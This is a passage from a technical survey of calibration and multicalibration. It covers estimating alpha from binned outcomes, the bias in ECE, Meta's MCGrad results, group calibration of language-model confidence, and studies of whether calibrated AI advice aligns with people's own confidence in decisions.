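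A corrected version counts the people in each level set. Suppose $S'$ contains $m$ level sets with at least $n$ people in each. With probability at least $1-\xi$, every observed rate is within

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\xi)}{2n}}$$

of the average true probability, so an $\alpha$-calibrated predictor is observably $(\alpha + t)$-calibrated. If $t \le \alpha$, this gives the $2\alpha$ of the claim. The doubled tolerance also leaves room to exclude smaller level sets, as long as they hold no more than a further share $\alpha$ of the population.

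The predictor must also be fixed before the outcomes are known. Suppose everyone has a true probability of 0.5, and someone who has seen the outcomes assigns 0.48 to each person with outcome 1 and 0.52 to each person with outcome 0. Each prediction is within 0.02 of the true probability but differs by 0.52 from the observed frequency in its level set, even if both level sets are large. A check should therefore use cases left out of training.

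Outcomes may also depend on one another. In a recession, many borrowers default together, so a lender's predictions of repayment may look far too high even if they were right given what anyone knew beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that their algorithms still achieve observable calibration in such cases, because this property compares predictions only with the outcomes that occurred.

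### An estimate from binned outcomes

Since single values rarely have enough cases, a practical check works with bins:

1. Take labelled cases that the model has not seen, and choose the bins without looking at the outcomes.
2. In each bin, compute the gap between the average confidence value and the share of cases with outcome 1.
3. Sort the bins from the largest gap to the smallest.
4. Exclude bins in this order, one at a time. At each stage, starting with no exclusions, note the excluded share or the largest remaining gap, whichever is larger. The smallest number noted is the estimate of alpha.

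Step 4 must remove whole bins, although the definition allows $S'$ to include only part of a level set. The check uses outcomes instead of true probabilities, so a lender that could remove part of a bin could improve its score by leaving out individual borrowers who defaulted. The procedure therefore estimates the stricter alpha, for which $S'$ must include all or none of each level set.

Suppose the lender obtains repayment records for a sample of 1,000 applicants. Its model outputs five confidence values, and each has its own bin. The margins below come from the formula for $t$ with $m = 5$ and $\xi = 0.05$, so all five hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence.

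| Confidence value | Cases | Repaid | Observed gap | Margin | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 31 | 0.28 | 0.230 | 0.510 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 148 | 0.04 | 0.115 | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 39 | 0.03 | 0.094 | 0.124 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.115 | 0.135 |

With no bins excluded, the number is 0.28. Excluding the bin at 0.9 removes 5 percent of the cases and leaves a largest gap of 0.04, so the number falls to 0.05, the larger of the two. Excluding the bin at 0.7 as well raises it to 0.25. The estimate is the smallest of these numbers, 0.05, which happens to equal the model's actual alpha.

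Repeating the steps with the upper limits in place of the observed gaps gives 0.155. Increasing a gap never lowers alpha, so 0.155 is a valid upper limit at 95 percent confidence if the bins' shares of the population are known. They usually are, because anyone with the model can compute confidence values for people whose outcomes are unknown. The limit also applies to the original alpha, which is never larger than the stricter one.

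### How much data a check needs

With five bins and 95 percent joint confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,060 cases per bin. The lender's top bin has 50 cases, which gives a margin of 0.23. Only one applicant in twenty receives the value 0.9, so a random sample would need about 21,200 applicants to supply 1,060 of them. Choosing cases by their confidence value would require only 1,060 outcomes per bin, or 5,300 in total.

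Another problem is that lenders learn only whether the people they lent to repaid. If this lender approves only applicants in the 0.9 bin, it has no outcomes for the other 95 percent. The estimate of alpha excludes the 0.9 bin, which is the only one the lender can check.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin wide enough for the worst case, a rate near one half. Gupta and colleagues use a bound that takes the observed variance into account, which can narrow the margin for rare events. For a bin with 10,000 cases and an observed rate of 1 percent, their margin is about 0.005, compared with 0.016 from Hoeffding. With 1,060 cases and a rate near one half, their margin is wider, at 0.068 compared with 0.05.

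Checking many groups at once widens the margins only a little, because they depend on the logarithm of the number of bins. For 20 groups with five bins each, a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,660 cases per bin, compared with 1,060 for one group. The harder part is finding enough members of small groups. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population and its members are spread evenly over the bins, a random sample needs about 166,000 people.

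The auditor must also decide which groups to check. *Measuring multi-calibration* generates them automatically by choosing a recorded feature at random, splitting the population near that feature's median, keeping one half and repeating. It includes every group produced by these splits, down to a minimum size of about ten. By the calculation above, a group of ten is far too small to give a useful confidence interval on its own.

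### Bias and the choice of bins

The most common way to estimate expected calibration error (ECE) is to put observed rates directly into its formula. This plug-in estimate is too high on average, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance errors in different bins cannot cancel. For example, a perfectly calibrated predictor might have ten confidence values close to 0.5, each given to 100 test cases. An observed rate then typically differs from the true rate by 0.04, so the plug-in ECE is about 0.04 although the true ECE is zero. With 100 values and ten cases each, the plug-in ECE is about 0.12. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that with $K$ bins and $n$ cases, the average excess is at most $\sqrt{K/n}$.

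The estimate of alpha has a larger bias because it depends on the worst bins rather than the average bin. For the same predictor with ten values, the estimate is typically about 0.09. The bias matters most for well-calibrated predictors. If the true gaps are much larger than the chance errors, the errors raise some gaps and lower others by about the same amount.

Wide bins cause the opposite error, making ECE look too low. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the predictions rise evenly from 0.495 to 0.505, the middle half of the cases all have outcome 1, and the rest all have outcome 0. The true ECE is 0.5. With two bins that meet at 0.5, each bin contains equal numbers of both outcomes, and the binned ECE is only 0.0025. With four bins of equal size, it is 0.5. Binned ECE can never exceed true ECE, so a low value is evidence that confidence matches outcomes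 on average within each bin, but not at each confidence value.

No better estimate avoids this problem when confidence values vary continuously. The same textbook considers any method that computes an upper limit on ECE and is valid for every possible population with probability at least $1-\xi$. With that same probability, the limit is at least the average distance between predictions and outcomes. If predictions are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and each equals the true probability of the outcome, this distance is about 0.49, however large the sample. An upper limit on alpha gives an upper limit on ECE through the earlier conversion, so the limit on alpha could not usually fall below 0.29. Alpha can be certified only for a predictor whose outputs have been rounded to a limited number of values.

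Distance from calibration is easier to certify. The textbook gives an upper limit on this distance that works for continuous predictors and shrinks as the sample grows. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the average limit at 95 percent confidence is at most about 0.135 with 10,000 cases and 0.026 with a million, if the number of bins is well chosen.

The order of the rows in a data file can change the measured calibration error. To make bins of equal size, software sorts the cases by confidence and then cuts the list. If many cases share a value, they are divided among bins in file order. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, traced false results about detectors of manipulated video to this step. Suppose a file lists 500 real images and then 500 fakes, and the detector gives all of them 0.5. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but each of ten bins contains only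 real images or only fakes, so the computed ECE is 0.5.

An earlier version of the study reported significant calibration gaps between demographic groups. After Biswas corrected the estimate, the confidence interval for every gap included zero. The test data covered only 70 people, so moderate gaps remain possible. Keeping all cases with the same value in one bin prevents the error in the earlier estimate and follows the definition of a level set.

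### When a separate correction helps

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) reports the first broad test of whether multicalibration algorithms improve on ordinary training. Hansen, Devic and colleagues used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as "Black Women" or "Married, Age > 60". They ran the algorithms more than 40,000 times, with many different settings. They measured ECE with ten bins and a smoothed version of ECE, each for the group with the highest error.

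For tables, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated on the groups too. These results are from a survey of medical expenditure with about 11,000 cases:

| Model | Correction | Worst-group smoothed ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | none | 0.086 | 86.4% |
| Neural network | 2018 algorithm | 0.104 | 83.5% |
| Neural network | isotonic regression | 0.089 | 86.4% |
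| Naive Bayes | none | 0.287 | 71.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 2018 algorithm | 0.104 | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | isotonic regression | 0.122 | 83.1% |

The 2018 algorithm gives the same results for both models, and Hansen and colleagues report the same figures for four other models. This is probably because the best setting gave all the training data to the correction and none to the model. About 17 percent of the cases in this dataset are positive, so labelling everyone negative would be right about 83 percent of the time. The corrected predictor is therefore better calibrated than naive Bayes mainly because it makes few distinctions between people.

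Part of the worst-group error may also be noise. On a group of 200 test cases spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07. The conclusion can also depend on the measure used. For a decision tree on the same data, a newer algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues reduced worst-group ECE from 0.261 to 0.156, but smoothed ECE only from 0.166 to 0.155, a drop within the variation between runs.

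The correction helped more with text and images, where there was more data. The 2018 algorithm reduced worst-group smoothed ECE in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model applied to tissue images. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression, which doesn't use group information, reduced it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the simple methods too. Their largest language models had 90 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

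### Multicalibration at Meta

Meta has since applied multicalibration to hundreds of models in use, which together make more than a million predictions per second. The method in *MCGrad* trains decision trees to correct a model's errors and gives them the model's prediction as an extra input. A tree can then pick out a group and a range of confidence values at the same time. Because each correction changes the predictions, the method repeats the process until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Users name the features that matter to them but don't have to define groups.

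The benchmark tests cover 11 public datasets with 11,000 to 3.2 million cases, and logistic regression supplies the original predictions. In the paper, MCE stands for multicalibration error, not maximum calibration error. It is the noise-scaled error of the worst group, introduced earlier, measured in standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated predictor averages about 1.6 on a single large group.

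Multicalibration error measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration rather than the size of the miscalibration. Two models may both be miscalibrated by 0.05, but that might be 20 standard deviations for one and only 2 for the other. The same miscalibration on a hundred times as many cases gives a multicalibration error ten times as high.

On groups generated from all the features, Meta's method reduced multicalibration error by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for the 2018 algorithm. On the groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, the reductions were 54, 16 and 36 percent, respectively. *MCGrad* presents its results as contradicting Hansen and colleagues' results on the value of isotonic regression. The amount of data explains some of the difference, because a small sample provides little evidence of miscalibration to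 correct. Meta's method reduced the error by only 3 percent on the medical survey and by 93 percent, its largest reduction, on a dataset with 3.2 million cases.

Meta also compared the method with Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, in live tests of 27 models. The new version did significantly better on 24 of them and replaced the old one. In an offline evaluation of 120 other models, ECE fell for 86 percent of them, and the median change was a reduction of 54 percent. In a second evaluation, of 65 models, the median reduction was 58 percent, but ECE rose by at least 26 percent for the worst tenth of models. Meta's engineers examined some of the failures and attributed most of them to mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

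These production figures are good evidence that the method improves prediction at scale, but they are not evidence of multicalibration because they all describe the whole population rather than individual groups.

### Language models

A language model's confidence in its answers can be checked by group in the same way, with label 1 for a correct answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of questions. They corrected an initial confidence score using groups based only on topic, and separately using those groups plus others based on the written reasoning before each answer, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Another language model assigned the answers to the reasoning groups.

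When grouped only by topic, computer-security answers with a confidence of 70 to 80 percent looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1 percent and an accuracy of 74.7 percent. But for about 39 percent of them, the reasoning had considered several plausible options, and only 50.0 percent of those answers were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest. The overconfidence on those answers and the underconfidence on the rest almost cancelled out.

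These percentages are consistent with as few as 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second. With samples that small, the joint margins would be 0.25 and 0.20, and only the first gap, 0.256, would exceed its margin, and only barely. The results over all the questions are stronger evidence. Adding the reasoning groups reduced the Brier score (mean squared error) on new answers by 4.5 to 15 percent on the four sets, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. Using the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration by topic compared with calibrating on all answers together, although the correction had no information about topics.

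Groups can also be defined by the people a question mentions. *Calibrated?* (2026) added cues about sexual orientation and religion to medical questions. It measured Brier scores and a confidence value based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. When the cue was homosexuality, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.05 points but its confidence fell by only 0.13. A rule that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would miss most of this decline.

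### Recovering alpha from published figures

None of these studies reports alpha under the 2018 definition. *MCGrad* describes its benchmark tests as the first to estimate the smallest alpha directly, but it uses its own definition, in which the tolerance depends on the noise in each group.

The published figures still narrow the possible values of the original alpha somewhat. The table does not account for sampling error and uses a single confidence value for each bin.

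| Published figure | Study | What follows for the original alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group ECE | Hansen and colleagues | A range. For the neural network on the medical survey, ECE is 0.106 and alpha is between 0.05 and 0.33 |
| Worst-group smoothed ECE | Hansen and colleagues | No useful upper limit. Alpha can be near 0.5 when smoothed ECE is near zero |
| Multicalibration error | *MCGrad*, benchmarks | No useful upper limit, because a predictor can hide large errors by using many values |
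| ECE for everyone | *MCGrad*, production | A range for the whole population, but not for any group |
| Average squared gap in a group | Fedorova and colleagues | At most the cube root, so 0.22 for an average squared gap of 0.01 |
| Brier score | Fedorova and colleagues, *Calibrated?* | At most the cube root, so 0.46 for a score of 0.1 |

The Brier score gives such a weak limit because it includes the unpredictability of the outcomes, which is large even for a perfect predictor.

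A study could let readers compute the estimate of alpha and its margins by publishing, for each group and bin, the number of cases, their average confidence and how many had outcome 1. With 20 groups and ten bins, this takes 200 rows.

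## Alpha-calibration in decisions made with AI advice

The earlier bounds on what a user loses by trusting a predictor assumed that the user knows only the confidence value. But a doctor who reads a classifier's output has usually examined the patient and formed her own opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked whether calibrated values are still enough for a user like her. They defined a second property, human-alignment, by analogy with alpha-calibration.

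### A person with her own confidence

In their model, a person studies a case and forms a confidence $h$ that its label is 1. She may know things that the classifier does not. Behavioural studies suggest that people distinguish only a few levels of confidence, so $h$ takes a small number of ordered values, such as low, medium and high. She then sees the classifier's confidence value $v$ and chooses 1 or 0. Her utility depends on the decision and the label, and is higher when they match. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, she should choose 1 whenever more than half of the cases with the same $h$ and $v$ have label 1.

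A policy is a rule for making this decision from $h$ and $v$. It is monotone if raising either or both values never changes the decision from 1 to 0. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person follows a monotone policy. For example, if a doctor treats a patient when she and the classifier are both 70 percent confident that treatment will help, she should also treat when both are 80 percent confident. This assumption is reasonable for people who don't know the true rate for every pair of values. Someone who knew those rates would follow them even where the resulting policy was not monotone. There is also evidence that people weigh advice against their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before the advice lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by 42 percent.

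### When calibrated advice defeats monotone policies

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that every monotone policy can do worse than the best policy, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the true rate rises with the person's own confidence. Their smallest construction has three levels of confidence for the classifier and three for the person. In the version below, a doctor must say which of 600 patients have a disease. Each filled cell represents 100 patients and shows the share who have the disease.

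| Doctor's confidence | $v = 0.4$ | $v = 0.5$ | $v = 0.8$ | All values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All levels | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |

The bottom row matches the classifier's values exactly, so its smallest alpha is 0. The doctor would be right for 60 percent of the patients whether she followed only the classifier or only her own confidence. The best policy is to diagnose the disease in the three cells with a rate of 0.8, which is right 80 percent of the time. But this policy is not monotone, because a highly confident doctor would have to diagnose the disease at $v = 0.4$, rule it out at 0.5 and diagnose it at 0.8.

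A monotone policy that diagnoses the disease at medium confidence and $v = 0.5$ must also do so at high confidence and $v = 0.5$, where only 20 percent of patients are ill. The best monotone policy makes this error and is right 70 percent of the time. The doctor gains only half as much from the advice as she could.

Calibration permits this because it averages over the doctor's confidence. Among patients about whom she is highly confident, the rate is 0.8 at the value 0.4 and 0.2 at the value 0.5. One such reversal is enough for the theorem, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez extend the construction to more levels and to continuous confidence values. Even a classifier that outputs the exact probability given everything it can observe can have this problem, because the doctor's confidence also reflects things the classifier cannot observe. Among patients with the same $v$, higher confidence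 may go with a lower rate. The theorem proves only that such populations exist, and finding out how often they occur requires data.

### Rules fixed in advance

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a related result about rules for combining a person's forecasts with an AI's without knowing how the two are related. Suppose both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and a fixed rule turns each pair of forecasts into a decision. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same forecaster, there is some population in which it is less accurate than the worse forecaster.

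Averaging the two forecasts shows how this can happen:

| Person's forecast | AI's forecast | Cases | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and each alone would be right in 10 of the 15 cases. When they disagree, the average is 0.55, so the rule predicts label 1 and is wrong every time. It is also wrong when both forecasts are 0.4, so it is right in 7 of the 15 cases. Deferring to the more confident forecaster gives the same result.

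A different monotone rule, which predicts label 1 only when both forecasts are 0.7, would be right in 13 cases, but choosing it requires knowing the outcomes for each pair of forecasts. Peng and colleagues explain that a forecast of 0.95 may be far from calibrated once one also knows the other forecast. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 is safe to follow whatever the other forecast is, so one workable arrangement is to let one party decide and the other correct only errors it is certain of.

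### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that rules out large reversals. Let $S_h$ be the cases in which the person's confidence is $h$. The classifier is $\alpha$-aligned with the person if every $S_h$ has a kept part $S'_h$ with $|S'_h| \ge (1-\alpha/2)|S_h|$ such that

$$r_{h_1,v_1} - r_{h_2,v_2} \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } h_1 \le h_2 \text{ and } v_1 \le v_2 ,$$

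where $r_{h,v}$ is the rate of label 1 among the members of $S'_h$ to whom the classifier gives the value $v$. In other words, the true rate never falls by more than $\alpha$ when both confidences rise or stay the same.

Like alpha-calibration, the definition allows a fraction of cases to be excluded, but the fraction is half as large and applies separately to each level of the person's confidence. At $\alpha = 0.05$, up to 2.5 percent of the cases about which the doctor is highly confident can be excluded. If everyone in a cell has the same true probability, the classifier in the doctor's example is only 0.6-aligned, because at $v = 0.5$ the rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when her confidence rises from medium to high.

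Alignment concerns only the order of the rates. If a classifier halved all its values, it would be badly calibrated, but its alignment would not change. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore define a combined property, $\alpha$-aligned calibration, for values that should be both useful to the person and meaningful as probabilities.

### How much utility alignment protects

If a classifier is $\alpha$-aligned, some monotone policy comes close to the best policy. Write $u(t,y)$ for the utility of decision $t$ when the label is $y$. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez bound the average loss by

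$$\alpha\Bigl[\,u(1,1) - u(0,1) + \tfrac{3}{2}\bigl(u(0,0) - u(1,0)\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

The loss is at most $2.5\alpha$ when a correct decision has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0. The loss is zero with perfect alignment.

A simplified version of their argument explains the 2.5. Suppose the person chooses 1 at $(h,v)$ if the kept part has a rate of at least 0.5 there or at some pair where neither value is higher. This policy is monotone, because raising $h$ or $v$ only adds pairs that can qualify. When it chooses 0, the rate in the kept part is below 0.5, so 0 is the better choice there. When it chooses 1, alignment ensures that the rate is at least $0.5 - \alpha$. Choosing 1 is then right with probability at least $0.5 - \alpha$ and choosing 0 with probability at most $0.5 + \alpha$, so the loss is at most $2\alpha$. The excluded cases make up at most $\alpha/2$ of each level and lose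 at most 1 each, which adds at most $0.5\alpha$.

The guarantee is weak at realistic tolerances. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it allows a loss of 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. The actual loss can be much smaller. For example, when two equally common pairs have rates of $0.5 + \alpha/2$ and $0.5 - \alpha/2$ in the wrong order, the best monotone policy loses $0.5\alpha$.

When the stakes are unequal, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the earlier example of a treatment whose possible benefit is 19 times its possible harm, the bound is $20.5\alpha$ times the harm. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this is slightly more than the harm of one unnecessary treatment per patient. Treating everyone is also a monotone policy, and its loss is never more than one unnecessary treatment per patient.

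### Multicalibration on the person's confidence levels

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the classifier separately at each level of the person's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that $(\alpha/2)$-multicalibration on the groups $S_h$ is enough. It gives every $S_h$ a kept part of the required size, in which every rate is within $\alpha/2$ of $v$. If $v_1 \le v_2$, it follows that

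$$r_{h_1,v_1} \;\le\; v_1 + \frac{\alpha}{2} \;\le\; v_2 + \frac{\alpha}{2} \;\le\; r_{h_2,v_2} + \alpha ,$$

which is the alignment condition. The classifier is then also $(\alpha/2)$-calibrated overall.

The argument does not depend on $h_1 \le h_2$, so multicalibration gives more than alignment requires. If multicalibration holds exactly, the true rate at every pair is $v$, whatever the person's confidence. Then $h$ adds no information about the outcome beyond $v$, and the person should follow $v$ alone. In the doctor's example, the multicalibrated classifier would report 0.2 or 0.8 for each cell, and a doctor who diagnosed the disease whenever the value was above 0.5 would be right 80 percent of the time.

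The person must state her confidence before she sees any advice, and the classifier must use it as an input, which most systems today do not do. Uniform-mass binning at each level of her confidence is enough to learn the adjustment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that algorithms designed only for alignment would need less data.

### Four tasks with human predictions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in a public dataset of people who made predictions before and after seeing advice. They kept the 15,063 predictions of 471 American participants who had been told in the original experiment that the advice was 80 percent accurate. The four tasks were to identify the period of a painting, detect sarcasm in online comments, recognise a city in a photograph, and judge from census data whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The "AI" advice was a noisy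 average of answers from about 50 human labellers.

The predictions were sorted into cells by three levels of human confidence and eight bins of AI confidence. Two cells counted as a violation if the true rate fell from one to the other although neither the human's confidence nor the AI's did. The city task had one violation. The census task had the most, and its largest drop in the true rate was 0.298. On average, people raised their confidence more when the advice was more confident, whatever their initial confidence, which supports the assumption of monotone policies.

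The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random case with label 1 receives a higher confidence than a random case with label 0. Advice improved people's AUC on all four tasks, but people with advice had a higher AUC than the advice alone only on the city task, which was the best aligned.

This pattern fits the theory, but the other results fit less well. On the painting task, the largest drop was only 0.058, yet advised people reached 82.0 percent while the advice alone reached 86.7. On the badly aligned census task, advised people reached 79.9 percent, nearly matching the advice alone at 80.0. Advised people improved on unaided judgment by 9.3 points on paintings and 2.6 on census data, which does follow the theory. Each task also had only about 32 different items, roughly four per bin of advice, so a few unusual items could produce or hide a violation.

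Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution. The data are an observational comparison of different tasks, so they cannot show that better alignment would improve decisions on any one task.

### A card game with controlled alignment

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this directly by varying alignment within a single task. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The participant then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise the guess. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

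The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each of its 12 values there were two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the value indicated and one with fewer by the same number, and every participant saw both. The experimenters controlled alignment by choosing which 21 cards participants saw. The first group saw too few red cards from piles with more red than the AI's value indicated, and too many from piles with less. At any AI value, these participants were therefore less confident of red when red was more likely. A second group had the opposite bias and a third had none. A fourth group had the same bias as the first, but the experimenters had recalibrated the AI's values separately for four levels of human confidence, using data from 302 further participants.

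| Cards shown | Participants | Largest alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's value | 102 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased away from it | 100 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 99 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased towards it, AI realigned | 100 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The first three groups had the same AI, so the differences in their measured ECE are probably due to chance in the card draws. The outcome measured was the share of final guesses that named the majority colour. When the first guess was wrong, this share was at least 0.15 higher in the two better aligned groups than in the least aligned one. The estimated odds that this improvement was real were above 100 to 1. When the first guess was right, the share was lower in the better aligned groups, by 0.01 and 0.02.

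The card selection may explain much of the large effect. In the group with cards biased away from the AI's value, the AI's value was on the correct side of 50 percent whenever the bias misled participants about the majority colour. When the bias ran towards the AI's value, the AI could be wrong in the same rounds as the participants. Advice that is right where people are wrong corrects more errors, even if people use confidence values the same way in every group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report in an appendix that the best possible monotone policy was almost equally accurate in all groups, so the limit in their theorem cannot account for the difference.

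The fairest test of realignment compares the two groups that saw the same kind of cards. Realigning the AI reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and hardly changed ECE. It raised the share of best final guesses by 0.02, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this increase was decisive when the first guess was right, but the odds were only 2.6 to 1 when it was wrong. This is the best available evidence that calibrating advice to a person's confidence improves decisions, and the effect is small. A larger calibration sample or finer bins might increase it.

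### Learning when to follow the advice

Alignment may also make it easier to learn a good policy from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total utility a learner loses over $T$ decisions compared with someone who uses the best policy from the start. If the person's confidence has $H$ levels and the AI's has $B$, any learning method has regret of order at least $\sqrt{HBT}$ in some population, because the right decision may differ for each of the $HB$ pairs.

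Under perfect alignment, the best policy has one threshold for each level of human confidence: choose 1 if the AI's value is above it and 0 otherwise. The learner then needs only $H$ thresholds, and every case at a given level helps to estimate that level's threshold. Regret falls to order $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, which no longer depends on the number of AI values, $B$. With four confidence levels, 100 AI values and 10,000 decisions, regret is 2,000 without alignment and about 610 with it, ignoring constants. With only ten AI values, regret without alignment is about 630, so alignment offers little advantage when the AI's values are coarse.

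Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Learning algorithms that assumed a threshold had lower regret than one that treated each pair separately, except on the census task. This was possible even though none of the datasets was perfectly aligned, because a threshold works as long as the true rate rises with the AI's value at each level of human confidence.

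The learners were computer programs, so the experiment shows that the data contain an easier problem but does not show that people solve it faster. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the label after every decision, but lenders do not.

### Calibrated values with and without feedback

People can learn to correct for some kinds of miscalibration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge in 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was correct, with its stated confidence as the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. Participants learned the result after each round.

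| Version of the AI | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with lower confidence on correct answers | 42% | 69% |

Even the standard version was far from calibrated. By its published settings, about 96 percent of answers with a stated confidence of 60 percent were correct. People coped well as long as higher confidence meant higher accuracy, but 44 percent of those with the reversed version failed to learn it, compared with less than 15 percent in the other groups. This supports human-alignment's emphasis on order, but only indirectly, because the participants could not judge the answers themselves and so had no confidence of their own to combine with the AI's.

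Miscalibration does more harm when people get no feedback. In the first experiment in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities in photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when its average confidence was also 70 percent, by 7.2 points when it was 80 percent, and by 6.5 points when it was 60 percent. Only about a quarter of the people given miscalibrated advice noticed the problem.

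In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised it, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, including correct ones, and their results did not improve significantly. This doesn't conflict with Li and Steyvers's study, because participants there had immediate feedback for 50 rounds and no reason to fall back on their own judgment. In the photograph study, "calibrated" means only that the experimenters matched the average confidence to the accuracy, which is accuracy in expectation, a weaker condition than calibration at each confidence value.

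People sometimes make better decisions when the confidence an AI shows them is not calibrated. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people's final decisions were more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been, because this encouraged them to follow its advice. The 2025 paper itself adjusts a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities, and reports that this improved decisions.

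*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) studied what people retain from AI advice after it is removed. In its experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised with feedback, then with the output of a model that was 94 percent accurate, and finally took a test without either. One group of 100 saw the model's original probabilities, which were underconfident. A second group of 100 saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the predicted label.

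Only the cautious, miscalibrated version improved people's own calibration. That group's average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, or from a typical gap of about 25 percentage points to about 20. The novices had been too certain at the start, and the cautious model gave them an example of how certain to be, given their own ability. They did not learn which cells were hard to classify, since their ability to tell the two kinds apart improved no more than in the other groups.

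Participants had no advice during the test, so this experiment doesn't show that miscalibrated advice leads to better decisions. It covered one task in a single session, so the effect may not last or carry over to experts. The experiment does give a clear reason to show something other than the model's calibrated probability when teaching. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends that developers keep the calibrated probability available and label any version changed for teaching.
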